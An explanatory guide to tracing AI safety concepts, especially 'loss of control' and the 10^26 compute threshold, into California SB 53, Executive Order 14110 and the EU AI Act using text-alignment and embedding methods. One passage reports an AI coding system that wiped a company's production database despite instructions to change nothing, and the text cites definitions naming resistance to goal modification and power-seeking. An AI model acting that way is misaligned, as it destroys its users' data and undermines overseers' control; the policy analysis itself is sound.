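# How to trace AI safety research into laws and international declarations

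## What it means to say a legal concept came from AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Since 2023, several governments have adopted laws and declarations whose terms and rules also appear in that field's writings. A common explanation is that the field influenced those governments. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), for example, credits the "AI safety community" with recent successes in shaping how governments handle AI. Origin claims, which state that a concept in an official text came from a particular body of research, are easy to make but rather hard to check.

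California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law doesn't define "loss of control", but other passages and documents suggest where the phrase came from. The bill's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" among the dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had used almost the same words three months earlier to summarise the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts led by the computer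 scientist Yoshua Bengio.

This is strong documentary evidence of where the phrase came from. It doesn't establish whether the two reports are AI safety research, whether researchers had the idea first, or whether California would have regulated the same events without the reports.

### Five official texts

Most of the worked cases concern five texts, which handle the worry about control in different ways.

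President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about their training and testing of "dual-use foundation models". The definition of that term in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) includes models capable of "the evasion of human control or oversight". The order also set a compute threshold, a legal line based on the number of operations used to train a model, of 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

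Two days after Biden's signature, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has no legal force. In it, the signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Those words reappear in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Recital 110* (a recital is an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles) attributes them to "international approaches". The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

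The last two texts are California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to install shutdown mechanisms and submit to outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, its narrower successor, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

### The four parts of an origin claim

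To say that a concept in one of these texts came from AI safety research is to assert four things at once:

1. The researchers had the idea first.
2. The idea reached the people who drafted the text.
3. The drafters used it.
4. Without the research, the text would have been different.

The first part is hard to establish for loss of control, even though publications carry dates. Bengio's team traced the concern to the earliest days of computer science, naming Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes its "deep historical roots". If modern researchers picked up an old worry and passed it on to legislators, we can say that the idea came through AI safety research, which is a weaker claim than saying it came from there. Ideas also move from government to AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety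 Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety policy that cites Executive Order 14110's list of risks, including "self-replication or propagation", to support the developer's own list. Anyone who later found those risks in both the company's policy and a new statute could easily credit the company with an idea that came from the White House.

The second part is transmission, the route by which an idea reached the drafters. Shortly after the executive order appeared, a writer for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, described the order's rule on disclosing training runs "as recommended in a recent Carnegie piece". This is evidence that the recommendation came before the order, but hardly evidence that anyone in the White House had read the piece. Other people may well have been recommending the same thing.

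Drafters can also read a work and ignore it, or cite it to support a choice they had already made. The legislature praises the working group behind the California report in SB 53's findings. But Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, two months before the group released a draft, so the praise alone does not prove that any particular provision came from the report.

The fourth part is the hardest to establish because it concerns a version of the law that was never written. It helps to ask what would change if the words were removed. If SB 53's list of reportable incidents didn't include "loss of control", developers would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and one form of catastrophic risk is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But that category requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage.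 Developers would probably not have to report a runaway model that injured one person, so the phrase has legal consequences. Still, a drafter who didn't know the research might have covered the same case in other words.

An origin claim needs all four parts to be true, so someone who is 80% sure of each part, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of the whole claim (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41).

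### Five things that can travel

"Concept" is also too coarse a unit to trace, because a word, a definition, a number, a regulatory mechanism or a rationale can each move from one text to another without the others.

The phrase "loss of control" is a poor guide to where the concept came from. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that regulators outside AI apply it to aircraft that leave their flight path, skidding cars, runaway nuclear reactions, missing radioactive sources and leaked personal data. Most of the 130 works they reviewed as relevant to future AI risks did not contain the phrase, which they suspect is a recent label. A search for the phrase would therefore return a lot of aviation regulation and miss much of the AI literature on the danger it now names.

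Documents can also use the same term but define it differently. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complains that even people who write about loss of control at length do not first define control. Two official or semi-official definitions of loss of control exist, and they conflict. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for GPAI models, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, describes the risk as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that AI systems be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a real incident in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU definition arguably covers the incident, but the report's does not, because people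 regained control without difficulty.

The rest of the European definition is more useful for tracing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the full definition, which lists causes such as "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour". Those phrases have far fewer ordinary uses, so finding them in both a research paper and a law would be stronger evidence of a connection. The same concept can also appear under different names. Bommasani and colleagues point out that what they call foundation models are roughly what the AI Act calls GPAI models, so a search for either term alone would miss the connection.

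Numbers are distinctive and easy to copy, so a shared number is good evidence that one text drew on another but poor evidence that its drafters adopted the reasoning behind it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same figure and wording as Executive Order 14110. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the high thresholds in US bills as inspired by the order. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a rule from one government to another by imitation, learning or competition. The nearest source of California's number is therefore the federal government, but the match between the two texts doesn't show whether research lay behind the federal figure.

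A legislature can accept researchers' worry about a risk and still reject a remedy for it. The later state bills that CSIS compared dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but most US bills kept loss of control as a risk to manage. A government can also borrow a mechanism and give different reasons for it. Biden's order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence. The findings of SB 53 justify disclosure partly on grounds of public trust and accountability. A researcher who had proposed disclosure to prevent catastrophes could fairly claim to have anticipated the mechanism in both texts, but would need more evidence to claim the rationale.

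### Where the research ends

"AI safety research" here covers academic papers, think-tank reports, posts on forums where researchers discuss unfinished work, and the safety policies that AI laboratories publish. Whether those policies count as research affects how much of California's SB 53 can be traced to it. In the bill's findings, the legislature states that major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use of frontier AI frameworks as good practice. If a laboratory's safety policy is research, the law's central mechanism has a documented origin in AI safety research. Otherwise, California made an industry custom compulsory, and the researchers' part in creating that custom needs separate proof.

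The California report is similarly hard to classify. Newsom requested it, and people from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment led the work. The reviewers of its draft included Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as law professors and a former politician, Janet Napolitano. Under a broad definition, the report is itself AI safety research and tracing SB 53 back to it can be enough, whereas a narrower definition treats it as a government-commissioned summary that brought other people's research to the legislature. The narrower definition seems more informative because it requires finding out which earlier work the report drew on.

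Some boundaries are much wider. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, includes engineers, graduate students, campaigners and some technology workers in general. He treats this community as an epistemic community, the political scientists' term for a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. The classic cases include the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. From that older literature Belfield takes five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments:

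- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers;
- respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions;
- the experts act early, or in a technical phase of policymaking;
- they are credible, and more united than their rivals.

He judged in 2020 that AI experts met all five. That makes their influence plausible in advance, but it doesn't establish whether a particular clause came from them. And if "AI safety research" covers everyone who works on or campaigns about AI, almost any expert advice to a government would confirm that a concept came from it, so the claim would mean little.

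### What lawmaking leaves on file

How thoroughly anyone can test the four parts depends on the records the drafters left, which vary greatly between kinds of text.

In California a legislator introduces a bill, committees hold hearings and amend it, both chambers vote, and the governor signs or vetoes the result. SB 53 went through three Senate committees between March and May 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Every amended version stays on file, along with the analyses that legislative staff write to brief members before committee hearings and votes of the full chamber. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), for instance, lists the bill's sponsoring organisations, supporters and opponents, and includes a statement from Wiener's office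 and long extracts from both sides' arguments.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament each adopt a position, and the three then negotiate a common text, largely in private. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. They reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act was signed the following June. Both opening positions were fixed before the Bletchley summit met in November 2023, so if the AI Act's drafters took the words on "issues of control" from the summit's declaration, they did so during the final negotiations or the editing that followed.

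An executive order goes through no public hearings, and its drafts normally stay inside the White House. Declarations are often even less documented. Delegations negotiate a draft until all can accept the wording, without a roll-call vote. The Bletchley summit left a final text without footnotes or named authors, and a short account by the host, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the declaration, for reasons that Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* calls "not entirely clear". Since outsiders cannot tell why China didn't sign, they will struggle to find out who proposed a particular phrase.

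### The two main rivals

Even with a complete file, two other explanations are especially hard to exclude. One is independent invention. A legislator who read about the wiped database could decide that AI systems need reliable human control without reading a research paper. The other is a shared source, an older text or practice that both researchers and lawmakers borrowed from. The "dual-use" in Biden's "dual-use foundation model" is a likely example. Export-control officials already used the term for goods with both civilian and military applications, and the Congressional Research Service compares the government's treatment of advanced AI to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement that covers items including sensors, lasers and avionics. A safety paper and a law could each have taken the term from export control.

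## Matching shared wording with alignment algorithms

Shared wording is the easiest evidence to collect for an origin claim, because computers can search for it in more documents than anyone could read. Researchers use the term "text reuse" when wording from one document reappears in another, either exactly or with slight changes. If two laws share a long and unusual run of words, probably one copied the other or both copied another source.

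The simplest programs compare the vocabulary of two documents and ignore word order. This works well for sorting bills by subject, but a bill that raises a tax and a bill that lowers it will have nearly the same vocabulary. Programs that also compare word order can pick out specific provisions. The best-known studies of legislation use such a technique, which biologists first used to compare genetic sequences.

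### Finding candidates and scoring them

The program first removes formatting and splits each document into sections. The US Code requires drafters to limit each section to a single proposition as far as possible, so a section is a reasonable stand-in for one proposal.

The program then looks for pairs of sections with some wording in common. It indexes every run of, say, ten words that occurs more than once, and keeps only the pairs that share several such runs. Scoring every pair would take too long, since 100,000 sections make about five billion pairs.

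Finally, the program scores each remaining pair by local alignment, which finds the best-matching stretches of two texts and ignores the rest. This suits legislation because a legislator may copy one clause from a long section and surround it with new material. A global comparison, which scores the two sections from beginning to end, would give the pair a low score because of the new material, despite the copied clause.

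Smith and Waterman (1981), in *Identification of Common Molecular Subsequences*, set out the standard way of doing this in three pages. The program draws up a table with the words of one text down the side and the words of the other along the top. Each cell H(i,j) holds the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. In its simplest form, the rule for filling in a cell is:

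H(i,j) = max( 0, H(i−1,j−1) + s, H(i−1,j) − g, H(i,j−1) − g )

The program takes the largest of four options:

- **H(i−1,j−1) + s** extends the alignment by one word in both texts. The value of s is a reward if the two words are the same and a penalty if they differ.
- **H(i−1,j) − g** skips a word in the first text, at a cost of g.
- **H(i,j−1) − g** skips a word in the second text, at the same cost.
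- **0** abandons an alignment whose score would otherwise be negative, so that a new one can start at the next word.

The table has an extra row and column of zeros at its edges so that the program can score the first words the same way as the rest. When the table is full, the program finds the largest number in it and traces the steps that produced that number back to a zero. The words along that path are the best alignment. Smith and Waterman also let the penalty for a gap depend on its length. Later users usually set a higher penalty for starting a gap than for continuing it, because an editor who inserts one word may well insert several.

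The zero only helps if unrelated texts tend to lose points. Smith and Waterman's example used RNA, which has four letters, and added 1 for a match and subtracted 1/3 for a mismatch. With those values, two random sequences would gain nothing on average (1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0). Unrelated English sentences have the same word in the same place much less than a quarter of the time, so a researcher comparing words can set a larger reward for a match.

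### California's definition, scored by hand

The compute threshold in California's SB 53 is a good test because Executive Order 14110 used the same wording two years earlier, and an even earlier research paper suggested the same number in different wording. The calculation below adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each mismatched or skipped word.

The number needs to be put in the same format in each text before they are compared. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has `10^26`, while the plain-text file of the order in the Federal Register has `10\26\`. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page becomes `1026` when the superscript is lost. A program that treated these as different words would find runs of 12 and four shared words instead of one run of 17.

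In SB 53 the word before the shared run is "foundation", and in the order it is "any". Those don't match, so the score stays at zero until the next word:

| Words in both texts | Matching words | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| model that was trained | 4 | 8 |
| using a quantity of computing power | 6 | 20 |
| greater than 10^26 | 3 | 26 |
| integer or floating-point operations | 4 | 34 |

The definition in SB 53 ends after "operations", while the order goes on to set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Extending the alignment would only lower the score, so the final score is 34.

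All 17 words count equally toward the score, although the number matters far more than the rest. If California had chosen 10^25, the law would have covered much smaller models, but the score would have fallen only to 31.

The research paper is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out in July 2023, nearly four months before the order. Its appendix discusses how a regulator might define the models that need oversight. One option it suggests, without firmly recommending it, is to cover "any foundation model that is trained with more than some amount of computational power", with 10^26 operations as an example. This is quite close to what California enacted. The table below shows the start of the alignment, with the paper's words down the side and SB 53's along the top.

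| | foundation | model | that | was | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **foundation** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **model** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **that** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **is** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **trained** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The best path runs down the diagonal. Three matches bring the score to 6, the mismatch between "is" and "was" reduces it to 5, and "trained" raises it to 7. The two sentences also share "of", "power" and "10^26", which would add 6 points, but the mismatches and skipped words before them would subtract 8. The best alignment therefore stops at "trained", before the threshold.

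A score of 7 is very low. A sentence about copyright that mentioned "a foundation model that was trained" on novels would score 12 against SB 53, although it has nothing to do with computing power. The paper's best score against the executive order is 6.

A search ranked by score would therefore return the executive order as the closest match to California's definition and miss the paper. The paper would score 6 against the order whether White House officials had read it and rewritten its suggestion in legal language or had never heard of it.

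### Tracing the Affordable Care Act

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp brought the method to political science in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014). They wanted to follow proposals instead of bills, because a bill that fails can still become law as part of another. Their main case was the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the 906-page US health insurance reform known as Obamacare.

They defined a policy idea narrowly, as a passage that confers legal authority by specifying what governments, private bodies or citizens can or cannot do. One example is the Act's rule that employers must give nursing mothers reasonable breaks to express milk. By this definition, "universal health care" is an objective, not a policy idea, and a single law can contain hundreds of ideas.

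Their database held all 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills from the 111th Congress (2009–10). Splitting these versions into sections produced 119,704 distinct sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections. The researchers discarded very common runs of ten words, then kept the pairs that shared at least five of the remaining runs. The roughly 1.6 million pairs left yielded about 4 million alignments. They scored the alignments by character instead of by word, with 2 points for a match, −1 for a mismatch, −5 for opening a gap and −0.5 for each further character in the gap.

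To find out which scores indicated a shared policy idea, two of the authors and a research assistant read 3,400 alignments involving the final text of the Act, drawn at random from the top half of the list. They agreed more than 90% of the time on whether the two passages shared a policy idea. Only about 16% of the alignments showed a shared idea. In about another 15%, the passages contained different ideas, such as education subsidies for nurses in one bill and for dentists in another.

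The largest group was boilerplate, standard legal wording that recurs in many bills and so doesn't show where an idea came from. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a classifier on the hand-labelled examples to remove it, then found that an alignment score of 1,046 best separated shared ideas from the rest. In repeated tests on held-back examples, this procedure had a recall of 97.3%, meaning it flagged nearly all the real matches, and a precision of 65%, meaning about two-thirds of what it flagged was real.

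Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the classifier had missed. The team labelled another 2,000 high-scoring alignments to improve the classifier and required every match to contain "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended". The 65% precision predates these changes, so the final precision is probably higher, though the paper gives no new figure.

With the improved filter, 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. For 124 sections, the matching bill was published before any of the main committee bills on health reform. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and a slightly smaller share of the Senate ones, although every Republican opposed the Act. For instance, the nursing home provisions matched a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley. Congress's research service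 listed 13 related bills, but five had contributed nothing to the final text.

This is good evidence that the method can recover history that official records leave out. But Wilkerson and colleagues built it to find long copied provisions, and it would reject the match between SB 53 and the executive order. The pair would pass the first filter because the 17 shared words contain eight overlapping runs of ten. Those words total only 114 characters, though, which gives a score of 228. A perfect copy needs about 523 characters, or roughly 80 words of this kind, to reach the required 1,046. The match would also fail the second test because the shared text is a definition, which uses "means" and contains no "shall" or "must".

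Wilkerson and colleagues counted reporting duties and whistleblower protections among the provisions that are usually peripheral to a bill. In SB 53 they are central, because the law works mainly by making developers disclose things. A boilerplate filter trained on health and finance bills might therefore remove the provisions that a historian of AI policy most wants to trace.

### What the error rates mean in practice

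If the program flags 100 pairs of passages at 65% precision, about 65 of them share a policy idea, but the list doesn't show which ones. Because the precision estimate is uncertain, the number of real matches could be anywhere from 55 to 74. At 97.3% recall, the program would have missed about two other matches.

The program is therefore useful for listing passages to read, but a single flagged pair is weak evidence until someone has read it. A chain of flagged pairs is even weaker evidence. If a researcher traces a provision from a law to an earlier bill, and from that bill to an even earlier one, both links will be real only 42% of the time (0.65² ≈ 0.42), assuming the errors are independent.

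Precision also depends on how common real matches are. Wilkerson and colleagues' figures imply that their method wrongly flagged about 9% of the pairs that had no idea in common. That is tolerable when roughly one pair in six is a real match, as in their sample. But if only 100 of 10,000 pairs of passages from safety papers and statutes shared an idea, the same error rates would produce 97 real matches and nearly 900 false ones, for a precision of about 10%. Anyone who applies the method to a new collection therefore has to label a sample from it by hand before quoting an error rate.

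The 97.3% recall is the share of recognisably copied ideas that the score picked up. The annotators looked only at passages that already shared a good deal of wording, so ideas that a drafter had completely rewritten were not in the sample and could not count as misses. The share of all borrowed ideas that the score picked up must be lower, and the study provides no way to estimate it.

### Which text came first

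An alignment score is the same whichever text comes first, so researchers need other evidence, usually dates, to work out which text was copied from the other. Dates can mislead because members of Congress sometimes introduce identical bills at the same time, and a draft may circulate for months before anyone publishes it.

The Affordable Care Act was an unusually easy case. The bill that became the Act, H.R. 3590, dealt with home loans for military personnel until the Senate replaced its whole text with health reform in December 2009. Earlier versions contained no health provisions for others to copy, so matching text in earlier bills must have come before the Act's wording.

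Most laws are public as bills for months or years before they pass. Wilkerson and colleagues warned that matching wording in another bill may therefore have come from the future law, rather than the other way around. When they extended the search to the whole 111th Congress, about 44,000 alignments scored above the threshold. Only 3,860 linked the introduced version of a bill to another bill that later became law, and removing boilerplate and some highly repetitive subjects, such as tariffs, reduced the number to 2,474. Even in that set, the shared wording could have originated in an early version of the eventual law. Wilkerson and colleagues suggested comparing successive versions of a bill and tracing only the wording added along the way, but left that for future work.

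They acknowledged that sorting out the dates does not prove influence. Even for the Affordable Care Act, they wrote that it is "impossible to prove that another bill was the inspiration" for an idea in it, and that text reuse "cannot establish causality". Where they did claim influence, they relied on other evidence. For the rule on nursing mothers, this was a statement on Representative Carolyn Maloney's website that the provision came from her bill.

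The Act's best-known provision, the requirement that individuals buy health insurance, is another example. It had appeared in Republican bills in 1993 and in a Massachusetts reform of 2006. Mitt Romney, the state's governor at the time, said that he got the idea from the politician Newt Gingrich, and that Gingrich got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A database of bills from 2009 and 2010 contains none of those sources, and the evidence for the link to the think tank is Romney's account rather than an alignment.

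The executive order came out more than a year before Senator Wiener introduced SB 53, so the overall direction of borrowing is clear, but the route is less certain. His earlier bill, SB 1047, had used similar language in 2024. Its rule for fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer trains further), in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, refers to "a quantity of computing power equal to or greater than three times 10^25" operations. That clause scores 18 against SB 53's definition, well below the order's 34. But a drafter who started from SB 1047 and simplified the wording could have arrived at the order's version without consulting the order, so the text with the highest score is not necessarily the one the drafter used.

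### Half a million state bills

Wilkerson's team had tested the method within a single legislature, where drafters follow the same conventions. In *Text as Policy* (2018), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues applied it to about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures between 2008 and 2015. They considered the requirement of five shared ten-word runs too strict for bills from different states, because small formatting changes or a different state's name can break up a copied passage. Instead, they used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each bill and aligned the bill with each of them, scoring 3 for a matching word, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap.

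They also handled boilerplate differently. Instead of sorting passages into boilerplate and the rest, they reduced the score of any alignment whose vocabulary was common among alignments in general:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen alignments)

The similarity runs from 0 to 1, so a passage full of phrases like "be it enacted" loses much of its score, while a passage with rare words keeps most of it. No one has to label anything by hand. The paper doesn't claim that the method works better than Wilkerson's classifier, but the method is attractive for AI laws because a reporting duty with unusual wording would keep most of its score.

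The search produced about 225 million alignments, with a median score of 18. About 1.3 million scored above 100 and only 43,000 above 1,000, so extensive copying between states is rare compared with the number of possible pairs.

Linder and colleagues then checked the scores in three ways. The most direct check used tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan body that serves state lawmakers, groups bills on the same policy. Among 1,000 of these bills, pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to be in the same table (high precision), but most pairs from the same table scored much lower (low recall). On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, alignment scored 0.17, slightly but reliably better than the 0.15 for a simple comparison of vocabulary. Random guessing scored 0.06.

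The other checks were less direct. Earlier research had inferred which states tend to imitate which from the order in which they adopted more than a hundred policies. The expected amount of shared text was about 46% higher for pairs of states that research had linked. Legislators with similar ideologies also sponsored bills with more text in common, though the relationship was strong only among the highest scores. Both results are consistent with shared text reflecting shared policy, but neither shows who copied whom in any particular case.

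The low recall here and the 97.3% that Wilkerson and colleagues reported measure different things, so they don't conflict. Wilkerson's figure is the share of copied ideas that scored highly. Linder's is the share of bills on the same policy that have similar wording, which most do not. Linder's figure is more relevant to claims that a law came from AI safety research, since a paper and a statute are even less likely to share wording than two statutes. However, the tables group bills by topic, so some of the "missed" pairs may never have had a common source.

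Linder and colleagues suggested a cut-off of around 50 for finding highly similar bills. Their method scores the match between SB 53 and the executive order at 51 before adjusting for boilerplate, and that adjustment could easily bring it below the cut-off. The sentence from *Frontier AI Regulation* scores 10, less than the median for pairs of state bills.

Alignment can find sources outside government when those sources write like legislators. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin assembled nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group to study its influence on state laws. The proposals were written as legislation, so legislators could copy them directly. An AI safety organisation that drafted a model bill would leave the same kind of trace, but one that published only papers and reports probably would not.

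Newer programs are meant to avoid this problem by comparing meaning instead of wording. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, cut 91 model AI policies into overlapping chunks of 200 words and used a language model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This kind of comparison could well connect the paper's sentence to California's definition, but it would also connect many passages that only share a subject.

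## Text comparison on AI bills, and what it misses when wording changes

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) used text matching to compare 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decision-making with three model bills, which are drafts that other organisations write for legislators to adapt. The study looked for text copied from these drafts rather than from research papers. The team worked at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on AI laws.

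One model bill reportedly came from Workday, a company that sells human resources software. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators, finished the third in August 2024.

### Ten matching sentences

The collection held 240 bills from Congress and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., all introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Most had little to do with the dangers that AI safety researchers write about. When the team sorted the bills by subject, the two largest groups were bills on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, and bills on task forces to study AI.

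The program split each bill into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It then scored each pair of sentences from 0 to 100%, based on the number of character insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. Like local alignment, this "partial fuzzy ratio" uses the best-fitting stretch of the longer sentence, so it can find a copied clause with new material around it. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or more against it.

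The team first tried the score on a pair of bills with a known connection. The Lawyers' Committee had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, which reached the US Senate in September 2024. The Act's sentences matched those of the committee's model bill almost one to one and in the same order, except that the Act lacked the model bill's chapter on data security.

The search of the whole collection then produced 25 matches:

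| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In March 2024 the news site The Record reported that six state bills resembled the Workday draft. Pham and colleagues later confirmed most of that list, but Connecticut's SB 2 did not reach their threshold. Oklahoma's HB 3835 reached it but was not on the list.

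Under this rule, a bill with nine matching sentences gets the same result as a bill with none, so the result for Connecticut doesn't show that its drafters ignored the Workday text. The team chose a threshold of ten after looking at how many sentences typically matched, and because they wanted one figure for all three models. Unlike Wilkerson and colleagues in their work on the Affordable Care Act, the team did not have people label a sample of matches. Without an estimate of precision or recall, we can't tell whether the team's list or the journalists' is more accurate.

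Before comparing the texts, the team cut the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to their opening lines and the text around keywords such as "artificial intelligence", which left 23% of the average long bill. The comparison would also have missed any borrowed clause far from those keywords.

Three bills from 2023 matched the Workday draft, even though it did not become public until March 2024. Pham and colleagues could not explain this. Workday may have shown legislators its draft privately or based it on some of those bills. The Lawyers' Committee's model also matched four bills from 2023, but it did not come out until December of that year. The team used only the latest version of each bill, so the matching wording could also have been added in a later amendment.

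A rule that counts two texts as similar only if they have ten matching sentences would miss most of the borrowing that matters for AI safety. For example, the compute threshold in California's SB 53 follows Executive Order 14110 almost word for word, but it is only one sentence.

Model bills are also much easier to trace than research because they are already written in legal language. The clause in *Frontier AI Regulation* that suggests a compute threshold would score roughly 70% against California's definition, below the 80% cut-off.

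### Comparing meaning instead of wording

The usual way to look for a reworded idea is to compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a language model produces to represent meaning. Developers train the model on pairs of sentences that people have labelled, so that similar sentences get similar lists.

The standard measure of how similar two lists are is cosine similarity:

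similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a|, the length of list a, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score about 0. The same score can mean different things in different embedding models, so a cut-off that works for one may not work for another.

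Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared the guidance on AI in schools that 35 US states and Puerto Rico had issued, 1,539 pages in all, with a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative. To measure overlap in exact wording, they counted shared runs of five, eight and ten words. To measure overlap in meaning, they used embeddings and counted pairs of sentences with a similarity of at least 0.80 (which they treated as close paraphrase), 0.90 (near-duplicates) and 0.98 (verbatim).

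The comparison found 6,239 shared runs of ten words and 88 shared sentences at the 0.98 level of embedding similarity. The two figures are hard to compare because the runs overlap, so a single copied sentence of 30 words contains 21 of them. At 0.98, embeddings work almost like exact matching. The 88 sentences are therefore good evidence of copying, but they don't show how well embeddings find ideas that a state put in its own words.

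Memon and colleagues did not infer from either count who had copied whom. When they identified a source, they used other evidence. Wyoming's guidance reproduces TeachAI's template word for word, and templates are meant to be copied. Wisconsin's document describes some of its material as "borrowed from" Washington state.

Language models can also read the documents. Memon and colleagues had two people record whether each document covered a list of topics, then gave the same task to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude's answers differed from theirs in 145 of 1,080 cases, and when the researchers checked, they judged Claude correct in 60 of them. In one case, Claude identified a discussion of deepfakes in Delaware's guidance that both readers had missed, probably because the passage describes people "using AI tools to manipulate media in order to impersonate others" without using the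 word "deepfake".

A researcher could use a language model as a search agent in the same way. Given a clause from a law, the model would restate the idea in several ways, search for each version, read the results and return the earlier passages that seem closest. But a model asked for a source will usually find something plausible, whether or not the drafters saw it. It also cannot search private emails or unpublished drafts. In the school study, people rejected 85 of Claude's 145 objections, so someone has to read each passage the model returns.

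### Why similar meaning is weaker evidence

Matching by meaning produces more false matches than matching by wording, partly because there are so many pairs to compare. For example, comparing a law of 300 sentences with 100,000 sentences from safety papers means checking 30 million pairs. If the program wrongly flags only one unrelated pair in 100,000, it will still return about 300 false matches, an average of one per sentence in the law.

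Embeddings can also miss small differences in wording that have large legal consequences. "Developers must report incidents" and "developers need not report incidents" are about the same topic and share most of their words, so they may well get a high similarity score.

Even a correct match is less informative than an exact text match, because an embedding keeps the general idea of a passage but loses the unusual wording that would suggest copying. Many people have proposed that companies should test powerful AI models before releasing them, so a paper and a law that both say so could easily be unrelated. Embeddings are useful for finding passages that exact matching would miss, but a researcher then needs other evidence that the law's passage came from the paper.

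### From expert testimony to a bill

One way to reduce false matches is to search only the words that legislators are known to have heard. *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner, 2017), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, compared testimony at congressional hearings with the text of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that reformed US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It is the closest existing model for a study that traces AI safety research into legislation.

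Lerner collected about 12,000 speeches by 418 speakers and split five successive versions of the bill into sections. He then used plagiarism-detection software to find passages that shared at least five consecutive words, allowing some near matches. Matching on so few words produces many false matches, so Lerner removed agency names, turns of phrase and other meaningless matches by hand.
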